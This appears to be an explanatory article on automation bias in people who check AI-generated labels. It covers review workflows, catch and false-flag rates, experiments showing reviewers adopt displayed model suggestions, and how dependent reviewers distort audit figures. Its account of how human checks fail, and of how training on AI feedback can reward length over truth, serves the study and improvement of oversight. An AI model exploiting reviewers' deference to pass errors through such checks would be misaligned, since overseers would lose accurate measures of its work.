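# Automation bias in human reviewers of machine-generated labels

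## What is a human check of machine labels, and when is it independent?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence, including one's own judgment. Researchers first studied it in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where a person monitors a process that a computer largely runs. Much the same arrangement now exists in AI development. Developers need very large numbers of labels, such as that a message is spam, that an essay deserves 7 out of 10, or that one reply is better than another. An AI labeler is a model that assigns such a category, score or preference to an item, often with a written reason, and it can do this far faster than people can. A person, called the reviewer, then checks some of its output.

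Some of these labels become training data, and a model that learns from them also learns their systematic errors. Others become the answer key of a test set, the fixed set of items developers use to measure a model. A wrong label there lowers a good model's score or raises a bad one's. Preference labels are often used in reinforcement learning. When the labels come from people, raters compare pairs of answers, developers train a separate model to predict the raters' choices, and the chatbot earns reward for answers that this model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's judgments replace the human preference ratings. If those judgments systematically favour long answers over true ones, training rewards the chatbot for length.

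A developer who reports that people checked the labels is offering the reviewers' agreement as evidence that the labels are right. That agreement is good evidence only if the reviewers would have disagreed with wrong labels.

### One item in three workflows

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened. One answer is a fluent paragraph about Ferdinand de Lesseps and the shipping trade, and gives the year as 1859. The other is a single line with the year 1869. Digging began in 1859 and the canal opened ten years later, so the short answer is right. The AI labeler prefers the long one. Its rationale, the text it offers in support of the label, is that the long answer is more complete. (A rationale may or may not reflect how the model arrived at its label.)

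In an accept-or-correct workflow, the reviewer sees the question, both answers and the labeler's choice already selected, perhaps with the rationale underneath. The reviewer can accept the choice with one click, but to correct it they have to doubt a detail such as the year, look it up, change the selection and, in some tools, type a justification. Whatever the reviewer submits becomes the final label.

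Sample approval starts later, after the labeler has finished a batch of, say, 20,000 comparisons. Somebody draws 400 of them at random and a reviewer checks them. The whole batch passes if the share marked wrong stays under some limit. The canal item has a 1 in 50 chance of being sampled. If it is sampled and the reviewer lets it through, the mistake affects more than one label, because each sampled item represents fifty. If the reviewer misses ten errors in the sample, the estimated number of wrong labels in the batch will be about 500 too low.

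In blind relabeling, the reviewer sees the question and the two answers, but not the machine's label or rationale, and picks an answer. A program then compares the two labels. If the reviewer picks the short answer, the program shows a disagreement, which someone, such as a third person, has to settle because the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the reviewer or the machine was wrong. This takes more work than reviewing a displayed label, since there is no accept button and the reviewer has to label every item in full. Blind relabeling removes the influence of the displayed label, but the reviewer and the machine may still agree on a wrong answer for other reasons.

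A developer can also combine these procedures, for instance by drawing a sample and asking reviewers to label it blind. Whether the check is independent depends less on the size of the sample than on what the reviewer has seen before answering.

### Catch rate and false-flag rate

Every label under review is right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or flags it as wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. The figures below are invented and assume a batch of 1,000 labels with an error prevalence (the share of labels that are wrong) of 10%.

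| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer flags | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label is right | 846 (correct acceptance) | 54 (false flag) | 900 |
| Label is wrong | 41 (missed error) | 59 (caught error) | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer marks as wrong, here 59 out of 100, or 59%. The false-flag rate is the share of correct labels that the reviewer marks as wrong, here 54 out of 900, or 6%. Some papers report undercorrection, which is one minus the catch rate, and overcorrection, which is the false-flag rate. Under blind relabeling, a disagreement with the machine counts as a flag.

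Neither rate is enough alone. A reviewer who flags every label has a perfect catch rate, but the flags are useless. Accepting every label produces no false flags and the right decision on 900 of the 1,000 labels, even if the reviewer reads none of them. Raw agreement is an even worse measure because it includes shared mistakes, which made up 41 of the 887 agreements between the machine and the reviewer in the table.

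Checking labels requires a standard for what counts as wrong. The question of when the canal opened has a correct answer, but many preference comparisons do not. One letter of condolence may be better than another without either being an error. In such cases developers need a stand-in for the truth, such as the majority view of several careful raters, and any faults in the stand-in will affect the catch rates they compute from it.

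### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

Concern about human monitors is much older than AI labelers. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators in process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge thought people could not do this well. Vigilance experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, and operators stop monitoring closely once a system has run acceptably for a long period. Making them keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not adequate for them, even an attentive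 monitor has no sound basis for choosing which decisions to accept. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine labeler has the same problem.

In aviation research reported to NASA in *Automation*, Skitka distinguished omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one study, 80 students worked through a simulated flight task with gauges to watch and map points to report. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students who worked without it. For six other events, the aid gave a directive that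 the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six directives.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses to 100 events against about 84. An aid can raise average performance while making people worse on the events where it fails. Average performance may be what matters for someone flying a plane, but a reviewer can improve a set of labels only where the labeler is wrong, so the average is a poor measure of a check. The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed most of its bad directives, so simple overconfidence in the machine does not explain the result very well.

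Reviewers of machine labels mostly risk commission errors, because they nearly always have a label on the screen to follow. Omission errors arise when the machine's labels determine which items people see, for example when reviewers see only the answers marked unsafe.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that the most common measure of automation bias is agreement with incorrect AI recommendations (the share of missed errors in the table). This measure also counts reviewers as biased when they would have made the same mistake alone. Skitka's omission figures avoid this problem because an unaided group faced the same events. Her commission figures still have it because an unaided group receives no directives to follow, so it can't provide a comparison.

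Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has been reliable so far. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, observed that researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias separately, and proposed one attention-based model of both. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Romeo and Conti, who use the terms interchangeably, say it is still disputed whether they are one phenomenon or two. For label review it seems better to keep them separate, because a reviewer who did not look needs a different remedy from one who looked and then deferred to the machine.

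Anchoring is the pull of a first suggested answer on the answer a person then gives, and it can happen without a machine. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Presumably nobody took the wheel for an authority on the United Nations, so anchoring does not depend on trust in the source. A person's own partial calculation can also be an anchor. Students had five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw it as 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 among those who saw it in ascending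 order. Hiding a machine's label therefore removes one anchor but leaves the reviewer's own first impression in place.

In the canal example, a complacent reviewer has accepted the last 200 labels without finding a mistake and accepts this one without reading the year. A reviewer with automation bias reads the year and remembers that it should be 1869, but concludes that the model is probably right. With anchoring, if the labeler gave the long answer 9 out of 10, a reviewer who spots the wrong date might lower the score to 6, while someone who had never seen the 9 would have given it a 3. In practice these effects mix, and it is impossible to tell from an accepted wrong label alone which of them caused it.

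The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence of it in tasks assisted by generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets human overseers remain aware of the tendency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this mention. For some biometric identification systems, the article also forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. Those two people may well be independent of each other, but both are still checking a match that the machine proposed.

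### Causal and statistical independence

A reviewer can be causally or statistically independent of the machine. Reviewers are causally independent if they would have given the same answer without seeing the machine's label. They are statistically independent if they are no more likely to make mistakes on the items the machine gets wrong than on other items.

When there are only two possible labels, the statistical condition takes a simple form. Write *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-flag rate. On a wrong label the reviewer errs by accepting, which happens with probability 1 − *c*. On a right label the reviewer errs by flagging, with probability *f*. Statistical independence therefore requires

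1 − *c* = *f*.

The reviewer in the table errs on 41% of the wrong labels and 6% of the right ones, so the two error rates are far from equal. But the table does not show why, and at least two different kinds of reviewer could have produced these rates.

Suppose the reviewer worked blind. Of the 1,000 items, 100 pair a fluent false answer with a terse true one, as the canal item does. The labeler gets 80 of these wrong, and the reviewer, who has the same weakness for fluent prose, gets half of them wrong. On the 900 easier items, the labeler makes 20 mistakes and the reviewer errs 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent within each group, the reviewer misses 41 of the labeler's 100 errors (40 hard, 1 easy) and wrongly disputes 54 of the 900 correct labels (10 hard, 44 easy). Because the reviewer never saw a label, the reviewer's errors are causally independent of the labeler's,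 but they are far from statistically independent.

A hypothetical reviewer sees every label. Working alone, this person would be right about 91% of the time, whether or not the labeler was right. With the label on the screen, the reviewer accepts it without checking on 35% of items, chosen without regard to difficulty. The catch rate is 0.65 × 0.91, or 59%, and the false-flag rate is 0.65 × 0.09, or about 6%. The table is the same to within rounding, but this time showing the label to the reviewer caused the dependence.

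Statistical independence can also hold while causal independence fails, though this is less likely. Suppose the reviewer with the weakness for fluent prose sees the labels and is told to look for reasons against each one. If the resulting suspicion raises the catch rate to 90% and the false-flag rate to 10%, the reviewer errs on a tenth of the items in both rows of the table. The statistical condition then holds, even though seeing the labels has changed many answers.

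A developer can secure causal independence by hiding the label and anything that would reveal it, such as a screen layout that always puts the labeler's preferred option on the left. Screen design cannot guarantee statistical independence, which depends on whether the person and the model find the same items hard. Measuring it requires items whose right answers are already known. The two imagined reviewers with the identical table therefore need different remedies. Hiding the label would raise the deferring reviewer's catch rate from 59% to about 91%. It would not help the reviewer misled by fluent prose, who already works without seeing the label and would need better ways to check the facts.

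## How much does seeing the machine's label change a reviewer's answer?

Researchers can test whether a displayed label changes people's answers by giving two groups the same items and showing the label to only one group. The difference between the groups' answers is the effect of the label, so this directly tests whether the answers are causally independent of it. To tell whether the label made the answers better or worse, researchers also need to know the right answers. Each of the two largest recent experiments on label review has either a comparison group that didn't see the label or known right answers, but not both.

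### Pre-annotation before language models

Linguists were correcting machine labels long before large language models existed. In this practice, which they call pre-annotation, a program labels a text and people correct its labels instead of labeling the text from scratch. A typical task was part-of-speech tagging, in which every word gets a tag such as noun or verb. The word "can" is a verb in "I can swim" and a noun in "open the can", and a simple tagger will sometimes confuse the two.

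Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, had people tag parts of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, both from scratch and by correcting the output of taggers of differing accuracy (pre-annotation). Pre-annotation improved the quality of the tags, and even a rather inaccurate tagger made the work faster, but biases also appeared. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite this study for the point that people tend to make random errors without pre-annotation, while errors after pre-annotation follow a pattern. This difference can matter more than the number of errors. A majority vote among several people removes most random mistakes because they seldom make the same one, but it keeps a tagger's mistake if they all left it in place.

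In 2012 and 2014, Lingren and colleagues tested pre-annotation on clinical notes and clinical trial announcements, and judged quality by how well the annotators agreed. Beck and colleagues point out that this measure can overstate quality, since two people who corrected the same machine output may agree only because they saw the same suggestion.

### A subjective task: themes in conversations about vaccination

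The taggers of 2010 offered only a grammatical category, but a language model can propose an answer to almost any question about a text, including questions on which careful people differ. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 crowdworkers to mark themes in quotes from recorded group conversations. In the main part of the experiment, the quotes came from New Yorkers discussing health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had listed 20 themes, such as not wanting to get the virus, or stress, fear and uncertainty. Five people labeled each of 200 quotes, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

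A control group saw only the quote and the list of themes. The other groups also saw the themes that GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, had picked for that quote. One group saw them as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", and a second saw a heading that added that the tags came from AI. A third group saw them already highlighted on the answer form, much as in a workflow where reviewers accept or correct a machine's label. Everyone could choose any theme or none.

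The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that people also chose. The ranges cover the different ways of showing the suggestions.

| People who chose the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions on screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Without help, the majority left out 60 of every 100 themes that GPT-4 proposed. When people could see the suggestions, the majority left out only 13 to 19. If people still accepted the 40 they would have chosen anyway, seeing the suggestions reversed the majority's decision on 41 to 47 of the other 60, or between two-thirds and four-fifths. This figure is rough because a second unaided panel would also have differed somewhat from the first, but chance differences between panels would hardly double the overlap with GPT-4.

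Showing the suggestions mattered more than how they were presented. The majority adopted more than four-fifths of them whether or not the heading mentioned AI, although highlighting raised full consensus to 38%. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had somewhat less influence, and the majority adopted 65% of them.

Researchers often use majority labels like these as the answer key for scoring a model. Schroeder and colleagues did so with both kinds of label, using a measure called F1. It combines two questions about a theme. Precision is the share of the quotes the model gave the theme to where the answer key has it too. Recall is the share of the quotes that have the theme in the answer key where the model also found it. F1 is their harmonic mean, which comes to

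F1 = 2 × (quotes where both have the theme) ÷ (quotes where the model has it + quotes where the key has it).

F1 runs from 0 to 1. Suppose GPT-4 assigns a theme to 30 quotes, the unaided majority assigns it to 20, and 10 quotes are on both lists. F1 is 20 ÷ 50, or .40. Now suppose people see GPT-4's choices, keep their own 20 and add 12 more from GPT-4's list. The two lists then share 22 quotes, and F1 is 44 ÷ 62, or .71.

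In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes was .47 when scored against the majority labels of unaided reviewers, and .79 against those of reviewers who had read its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the human labels. Llama's score also rose, from .44 to .79, when the human labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

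GPT-4's score rose unevenly across themes. It went from .28 to .82 for trust and relationships with community organizations, but stayed at .81 for discussion of the post-pandemic future because the unaided majority and GPT-4 already agreed. It rose only from .45 to .55 for unmet community needs, so people did not simply accept every label GPT-4 gave.

People who saw suggestions for the New York quotes rated their understanding of the task and their confidence in their answers higher than the control group did. Schroeder and colleagues also included a few test questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed. People failed about 12% of these, with no significant difference between groups, so the suggestions apparently did not stop people from reading the quotes. But the test questions were easy by design and could detect little besides gross inattention.

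### When is a shift toward the machine an error?

Whether a remark about a vaccine expresses "basing decisions on data" depends partly on how broadly one reads the phrase. In the control group, the majority found this theme in 4 of the 200 quotes. In the group that saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the majority found it in 19. This moved the theme from the rarest personal motive on the list to a tie for second most common. An analyst could therefore draw quite different conclusions about why people in these communities got vaccinated, and the experiment cannot show which would be right.

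The aided answers could be the better ones. A person with 20 themes to consider may overlook some, and a suggestion may remind them of those. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, the model sometimes found examples that human annotators had missed. One was an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish did not look vegetarian, which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. The unaided answers were also an unreliable standard for comparison. Before the experiment, Schroeder and colleagues had 15 people label 19 quotes from the New York conversations, and agreement was only low to medium, depending on the theme.

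Another possible explanation is that the two models share an interpretation of some themes that most people do not. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more closely (an F1 of .62) than either did with the unaided majority, though perhaps only because people are noisier than models. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that interpretations may have differed on the theme of health education and support, where GPT-4 scored .20 against the unaided majority and .76 after people had seen the suggestions. If GPT-4 applied a different concept, people adopted that concept along with the label, and the resulting data measure something other than what the community workers meant when they wrote the list.

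To decide between these explanations, we would need labels from people who know the material well and have time to argue about the hard cases. Without such labels, we can conclude that seeing the suggestions changed the answers a great deal, but we don't know whether it improved them. Regardless of who was right, it made the answers worse for testing GPT-4, because that requires an answer key made without GPT-4's suggestions. The extra .32 in GPT-4's score reflects its influence on the key and is no evidence that its labels were good, even if many of them were.

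Researchers can remove some of the ambiguity by building a known slant into the suggestions. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose among job applicants with made-up résumés. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were. Participants' choices showed little bias without recommendations, but when the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time. It is hard to argue that people followed these recommendations because they noticed something they had overlooked. Choosing applicants differs from checking labels, but in both tasks a person sees a plausible answer and is free to reject it.

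### Policy experts, and whether review saves time

Crowdworkers might be unusually easy to sway because they have no background in the subject. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found that four experts on international policy were similarly swayed when they analyzed transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India.

The experts first had to identify the topics in the interviews. Two of the four received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4. The pair without the list merged their ideas into 27 topics, while the pair with it ended up with 12 and spent most of their effort grouping or deleting GPT-4's topics rather than adding their own. The experts read different transcripts, which may explain some of the gap. All four then agreed on a joint list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had not proposed in any form, so nothing in its list would have prompted a reviewer to add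 them. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly even though it took up little space in the interviews.

In the next stage, the experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to the paragraphs of four other interviews. Each expert labeled one interview unaided and another by checking labels suggested by GPT-4, so that each interview was labeled once each way, by different experts. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Average agreement between expert and model was .44 without suggestions and .72 with them. Agreement was higher with suggestions in all four interviews, by between .09 and .48. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4's precision rose from 44% without suggestions to 71% with them, and its recall rose from 58% to 80%.

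The reported p-value is tiny, but the test treats every paragraph as an independent observation. There were about 44 paragraphs per interview and only four people, and each person's habits affect all the paragraphs they label. The direction of the effect is convincing because it was the same each time, but its size could easily be different for another four experts.

By contrast, a very small study suggests that seeing the model's label has little effect. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes two annotators who checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for the remaining 160 texts. A moderate effect would be hard to detect with two people and 40 texts. The effect may also really have been small, since showing a label can change little when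 people would mostly have agreed with the model anyway. In the vaccination experiment, people would not have mostly agreed with the model on their own, so the label could change many more answers.

The researchers' choice shows why displayed labels are attractive, but the evidence that they save time is mixed. Choi's experts worked at about 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. These averages leave out one expert who was interrupted, and who was faster without suggestions. Schroeder's crowdworkers took an average of 54 seconds per quote unaided, 78 seconds with suggestions as text and 66 seconds with highlighted themes. The experiment therefore found no time saving, but it does not prove that suggestions slow people down. The groups that saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for some or all of the added time.

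Part of the difference may come from the length of the texts. The crowdworkers' quotes averaged about 600 characters, which a person can read in well under a minute, so a list of suggestions added to the reading. In an hour-long interview, highlighted passages with topics attached may spare an expert a lot of searching. The speed figures don't measure whether the expert still reads the other passages as carefully.

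### A factual task: checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues chose a task with definite answers. Companies report their greenhouse-gas emissions in three scopes: direct emissions, emissions from purchased electricity, and other indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers. Each of 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States looked at ten tables from company reports. Above each table, a statement gave the emissions for a certain year and scope "according to the AI", and the reviewer marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the statements, and they modeled the errors on ones that language models had made with the same kind of table. They had experts' answers for every table.

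They varied three things independently, which gave a two-by-two-by-two design with eight groups:

- Reviewers who marked a figure as incorrect either had to type in the correct value or did not.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the reviewers heard before they started that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task.

The results come from the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone. Four of the seven figures were wrong, an error rate of 57%, which is much higher than a developer would tolerate in a working AI labeler.

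How often reviewers caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of figures with a typing mistake or an invented number, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. Anyone can see both kinds of error by comparing the statement with the table. Reviewers caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke one of the rules for what counts, even though the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. They did even worse on one correct figure from a BlackBerry report, which 79% flagged as wrong, because recognizing it as correct required knowledge of two methods of accounting for electricity.

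These numbers do not measure how much seeing the label changed reviewers' answers. The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's figures, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, and many of the reviewers who accepted the rule-breaking figure might well have picked the same number themselves. The experiment can still show which features of the task make people more or less willing to contradict a figure already on the screen. The researchers had registered four hypotheses about this in advance.

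As expected, reviewers flagged fewer figures when each flag meant extra work. Those who had to supply the right value raised fewer false flags but also missed more errors.

Accuracy was slightly higher when reviewers had to enter a correction, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes and time spent. The abstract of the 2025 preprint suggests a loss of accuracy, because it links the requirement to less engagement and more acceptance of wrong suggestions. In the abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) report fewer corrections and more accepted errors but do not claim that the requirement lowered accuracy. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), contains an earlier version of the study with the full regression table. The table shows a clear drop in false flags, but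 the rise in missed errors is about as large as its standard error, so it could be noise. The data therefore support the claim that extra work makes people flag less, but not that it makes their decisions worse overall.

Reviewers behaved as though they wanted more evidence before objecting. A person who has to type in the right number may also look for it, fail to find a better one, and withdraw a mistaken objection. Whether requiring a correction is worthwhile depends on how many labels are wrong. In an invented example, the requirement leads reviewers to flag 66% of wrong labels instead of 70%, and 25% of correct labels instead of 30%. With the experiment's proportion of wrong labels, these changes would almost exactly cancel out in overall accuracy. In a batch of 1,000 labels with 50 errors, reviewers would raise about 48 fewer false flags, improving their accuracy by more than four points,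 but would miss two more errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only judge the figures and another correct those the first group flags.

**First impressions.** Catch rates and false-flag rates on the last seven tables were about the same whether the supposed AI had begun with three errors or none, although the researchers had also expected early errors to change how people treated the later figures. Reviewers may have judged each figure afresh, or arrived with opinions about AI that three examples could not change. Ten tables are too few to say much about complacency.

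Offering a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect either. If people miss an error because they do not understand the accounting rule, extra pay will not help them see it. The bonus was also small, and only one in ten reviewers could expect to get it. Results in Beck's dissertation weakly suggest that reviewers who had both the bonus and the duty to enter corrections flagged even less, but he tested several interactions, and the preprint treats them as making no meaningful difference.

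**Attitudes to AI.** A week earlier, some of the reviewers had answered six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. The sceptics raised more false flags but caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. In the dissertation's regression, reviewers whose liking for AI was above the median had about 38% higher odds of missing an error than those below it. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so a trait associated with scepticism, such as a habit of checking things, might explain the difference.

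Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. That ranking is less secure than the link between attitudes and performance, because time spent on the task and one of the contrasts between ethnic groups both have larger coefficients in the dissertation's table. The fastest quarter of reviewers missed considerably more errors than the rest, among whom extra time made little difference.

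More than half of the reviewers had never taken the survey and came straight from the crowdwork platform, as most hired reviewers would. Their accuracy and rate of missed errors resembled those of the reviewers who thought well of AI. Beck and colleagues suspect that AI researchers, who tend to view the technology favourably, may also miss more errors when they evaluate automated systems.

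## What does a dependent reviewer do to the numbers an audit reports?

When reviewers move toward the label on the screen, they change every figure that an auditor calculates from their answers. A simple model shows by how much for labels with two possible values, such as spam or not spam. The machine is right with probability *a*. On each item, the reviewer copies the machine's label with probability *c* (which here stands for copying, not the catch rate) and otherwise judges alone, with probability *h* of being right. The model assumes that copying is unrelated to how hard the item is, and that a reviewer who judges alone is no more likely to err where the machine errs. It therefore isolates the effect of losing causal independence. Any weaknesses that the person and the machine share would add to that effect.

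A reviewer who copies always agrees with the machine. A reviewer who judges alone agrees with it when both are right or both are wrong, because with two possible labels two wrong answers must be the same answer. So

agreement = *c* + (1 − *c*)[*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)].

To catch a wrong label, the reviewer has to judge alone and be right. To raise a false flag, the reviewer has to judge alone and be wrong:

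catch rate = (1 − *c*)*h*

false-flag rate = (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*).

The table shows this calculation for a machine that is right 80% of the time and a reviewer who is right 85% of the time when working alone.

| | Reviewer never copies | Reviewer copies half the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the machine | 71% | 85.5% |
| Cohen's kappa (both labels equally common) | .42 | .71 |
| Catch rate | 85% | 42.5% |
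| False-flag rate | 15% | 7.5% |
| Accuracy of the reviewer's answers | 85% | 82.5% |

Copying halves the reviewer's catch rate and slightly lowers their accuracy, yet both measures of agreement rise. An auditor who treats agreement as the machine's accuracy would report 85.5%, when the true figure is 80%. If the reviewer never copied, the auditor would report 71%, because the reviewer's own mistakes would count against the machine. At a copying rate of about 31%, the two distortions cancel and the auditor would report the correct figure by luck.

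An auditor can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the reviewer copied the machine's labels. A machine that is right 91% of the time and an independent reviewer who is right 93% of the time would agree on about 85% of items.

The same two distortions are known in other fields that judge a test against an imperfect standard. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, notes that errors in the standard usually make a classifier look worse than it is if they are independent of the classifier's errors, and better if the two are strongly correlated. In one of his simulations, the classifier is no better than a coin toss, and the standard is wrong on 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also gets wrong. When the two classes are equally common, the classifier and the standard agree 80% of the time. With weaker dependence, the direction of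 the distortion is harder to predict. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues analyzed a medical test and a reference standard that each had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 and moderately dependent errors. The test's apparent sensitivity was too low where the disease was rare and too high where it was common.

A human reviewer can make the same errors as a system without copying its labels. In dental imaging, for example, both can miss what a flat X-ray does not show. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, found that 34 of 44 studies of AI systems either judged the system against a human reading of the same image or did not make the standard clear. One commercial platform detected 92.3% of lesions when the standard was a consensus of people reading the same image, but 47.9% when it was a blinded reading of a three-dimensional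 scan.

### Kappa and agreement among reviewers

The formula for Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting agreement for chance matters most when one label is rare. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of statistics notes, gives the example of doctors who each rate 80% of caesareans as appropriate and would agree on 68% of cases even if they decided at random (.8 × .8 + .2 × .2). In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people coded survey responses without seeing a model's labels. On 100 randomly drawn responses, raw agreement was between 93% and 96%, but the model's kappa was .71 with one person and .66 with the other. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced around 80% agreement.

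Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement by copying. If both labels are equally common and a reviewer copies a fraction *c* of the machine's labels, kappa equals *c* + (1 − *c*) × (kappa without copying). A reviewer who copies half the labels and flips a coin for the rest would have a kappa of .50.

Dependence on the machine also raises agreement among reviewers. Two people who judge alone and are each right 85% of the time agree on 74.5% of items. If each copies half the machine's labels, they agree on 79%, though both are less accurate. Schroeder and colleagues point out that researchers can treat higher agreement as a good sign only if they are confident that the model's labels are more correct than people's.

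### From a flag rate to an error rate

Many auditors report the share of labels that reviewers flagged. Suppose 100 labels in a sample of 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewer flags 40% of the wrong labels and 2% of the correct ones. The reviewer then flags 40 wrong labels and 18 of the 900 correct ones, so the reported error rate is 5.8% when the true rate is 10%.

A flag rate can also be higher than the true error rate. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, the same reviewer would flag 2.4%, and most of the flags would be false. This reviewer's flag rate matches the true error rate only when about 3.2% of labels are wrong.

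A dependent reviewer also distorts comparisons over time. If the developer improves the labeler and cuts its error rate from 10% to 5%, the flag rate falls only from 5.8% to 3.9%. If the labeler doesn't change but the reviewer starts copying half of the labels they used to check, the flag rate falls to 2.9%. Anyone following the weekly figures would think the labeler had improved, and by more than it did in the first case.

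Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with screening tests, which miss some sick people and give some healthy people a positive result. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. In the terms of label review, the flags come from two sources:

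flag rate = catch rate × error rate + false-flag rate × (1 − error rate).

Solving for the error rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

error rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate).

In the example this is (5.8% − 2%) ÷ (40% − 2%), or 10%.

The algebra is exact, but the auditor has to know the reviewer's catch rate and false-flag rate, for instance from planted errors. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that those rates must also carry over to the sample in question. The reviewer who copies half the labels of a machine with a 20% error rate flags 14.5% of all the labels. If the auditor had measured this reviewer's catch and false-flag rates on blind work, at 85% and 15%, the correction would give an error rate of about −0.7%. With the rates that apply when the reviewer can see the machine's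 label, 42.5% and 7.5%, it gives 20%.

The rates also depend on how difficult the items are. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a reviewer who listened to recordings of refrigerator compressors that automatic detectors had already sorted. On deliberately difficult recordings, excluding those the reviewer could not decide, the reviewer recognized 19 of 21 faulty units but also called 11 of 19 non-faulty units faulty (58%). That false-flag rate could not apply to ordinary recordings, because the reviewer flagged only 13.3% of the units that the detectors had passed. For those units, Feng and colleagues assumed a false-flag rate of 5% to 10% and estimated that 4% to 10% of them actually needed action. Most of the width of that estimated range comes from the assumption.

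Even with correct rates, the corrected error rate is noisy. The correction divides by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can grow sharply when this difference is small. In the table above, copying reduces the difference from 70 to 35 percentage points. With a sample of 400 labels, that would raise the standard error of the corrected error rate from 3.2 to 5.0 points, even if the auditor knew both rates perfectly.

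Auditors usually have to estimate the error rates used in the correction from a small number of cases. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the test's false-positive rate came from only 32 women without HIV, and the standard error is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited whether recommended titles exist in a catalog. One of the rates rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected figures for that catalog fell below zero. The labeling form also showed people the AI judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this "anchors toward it".

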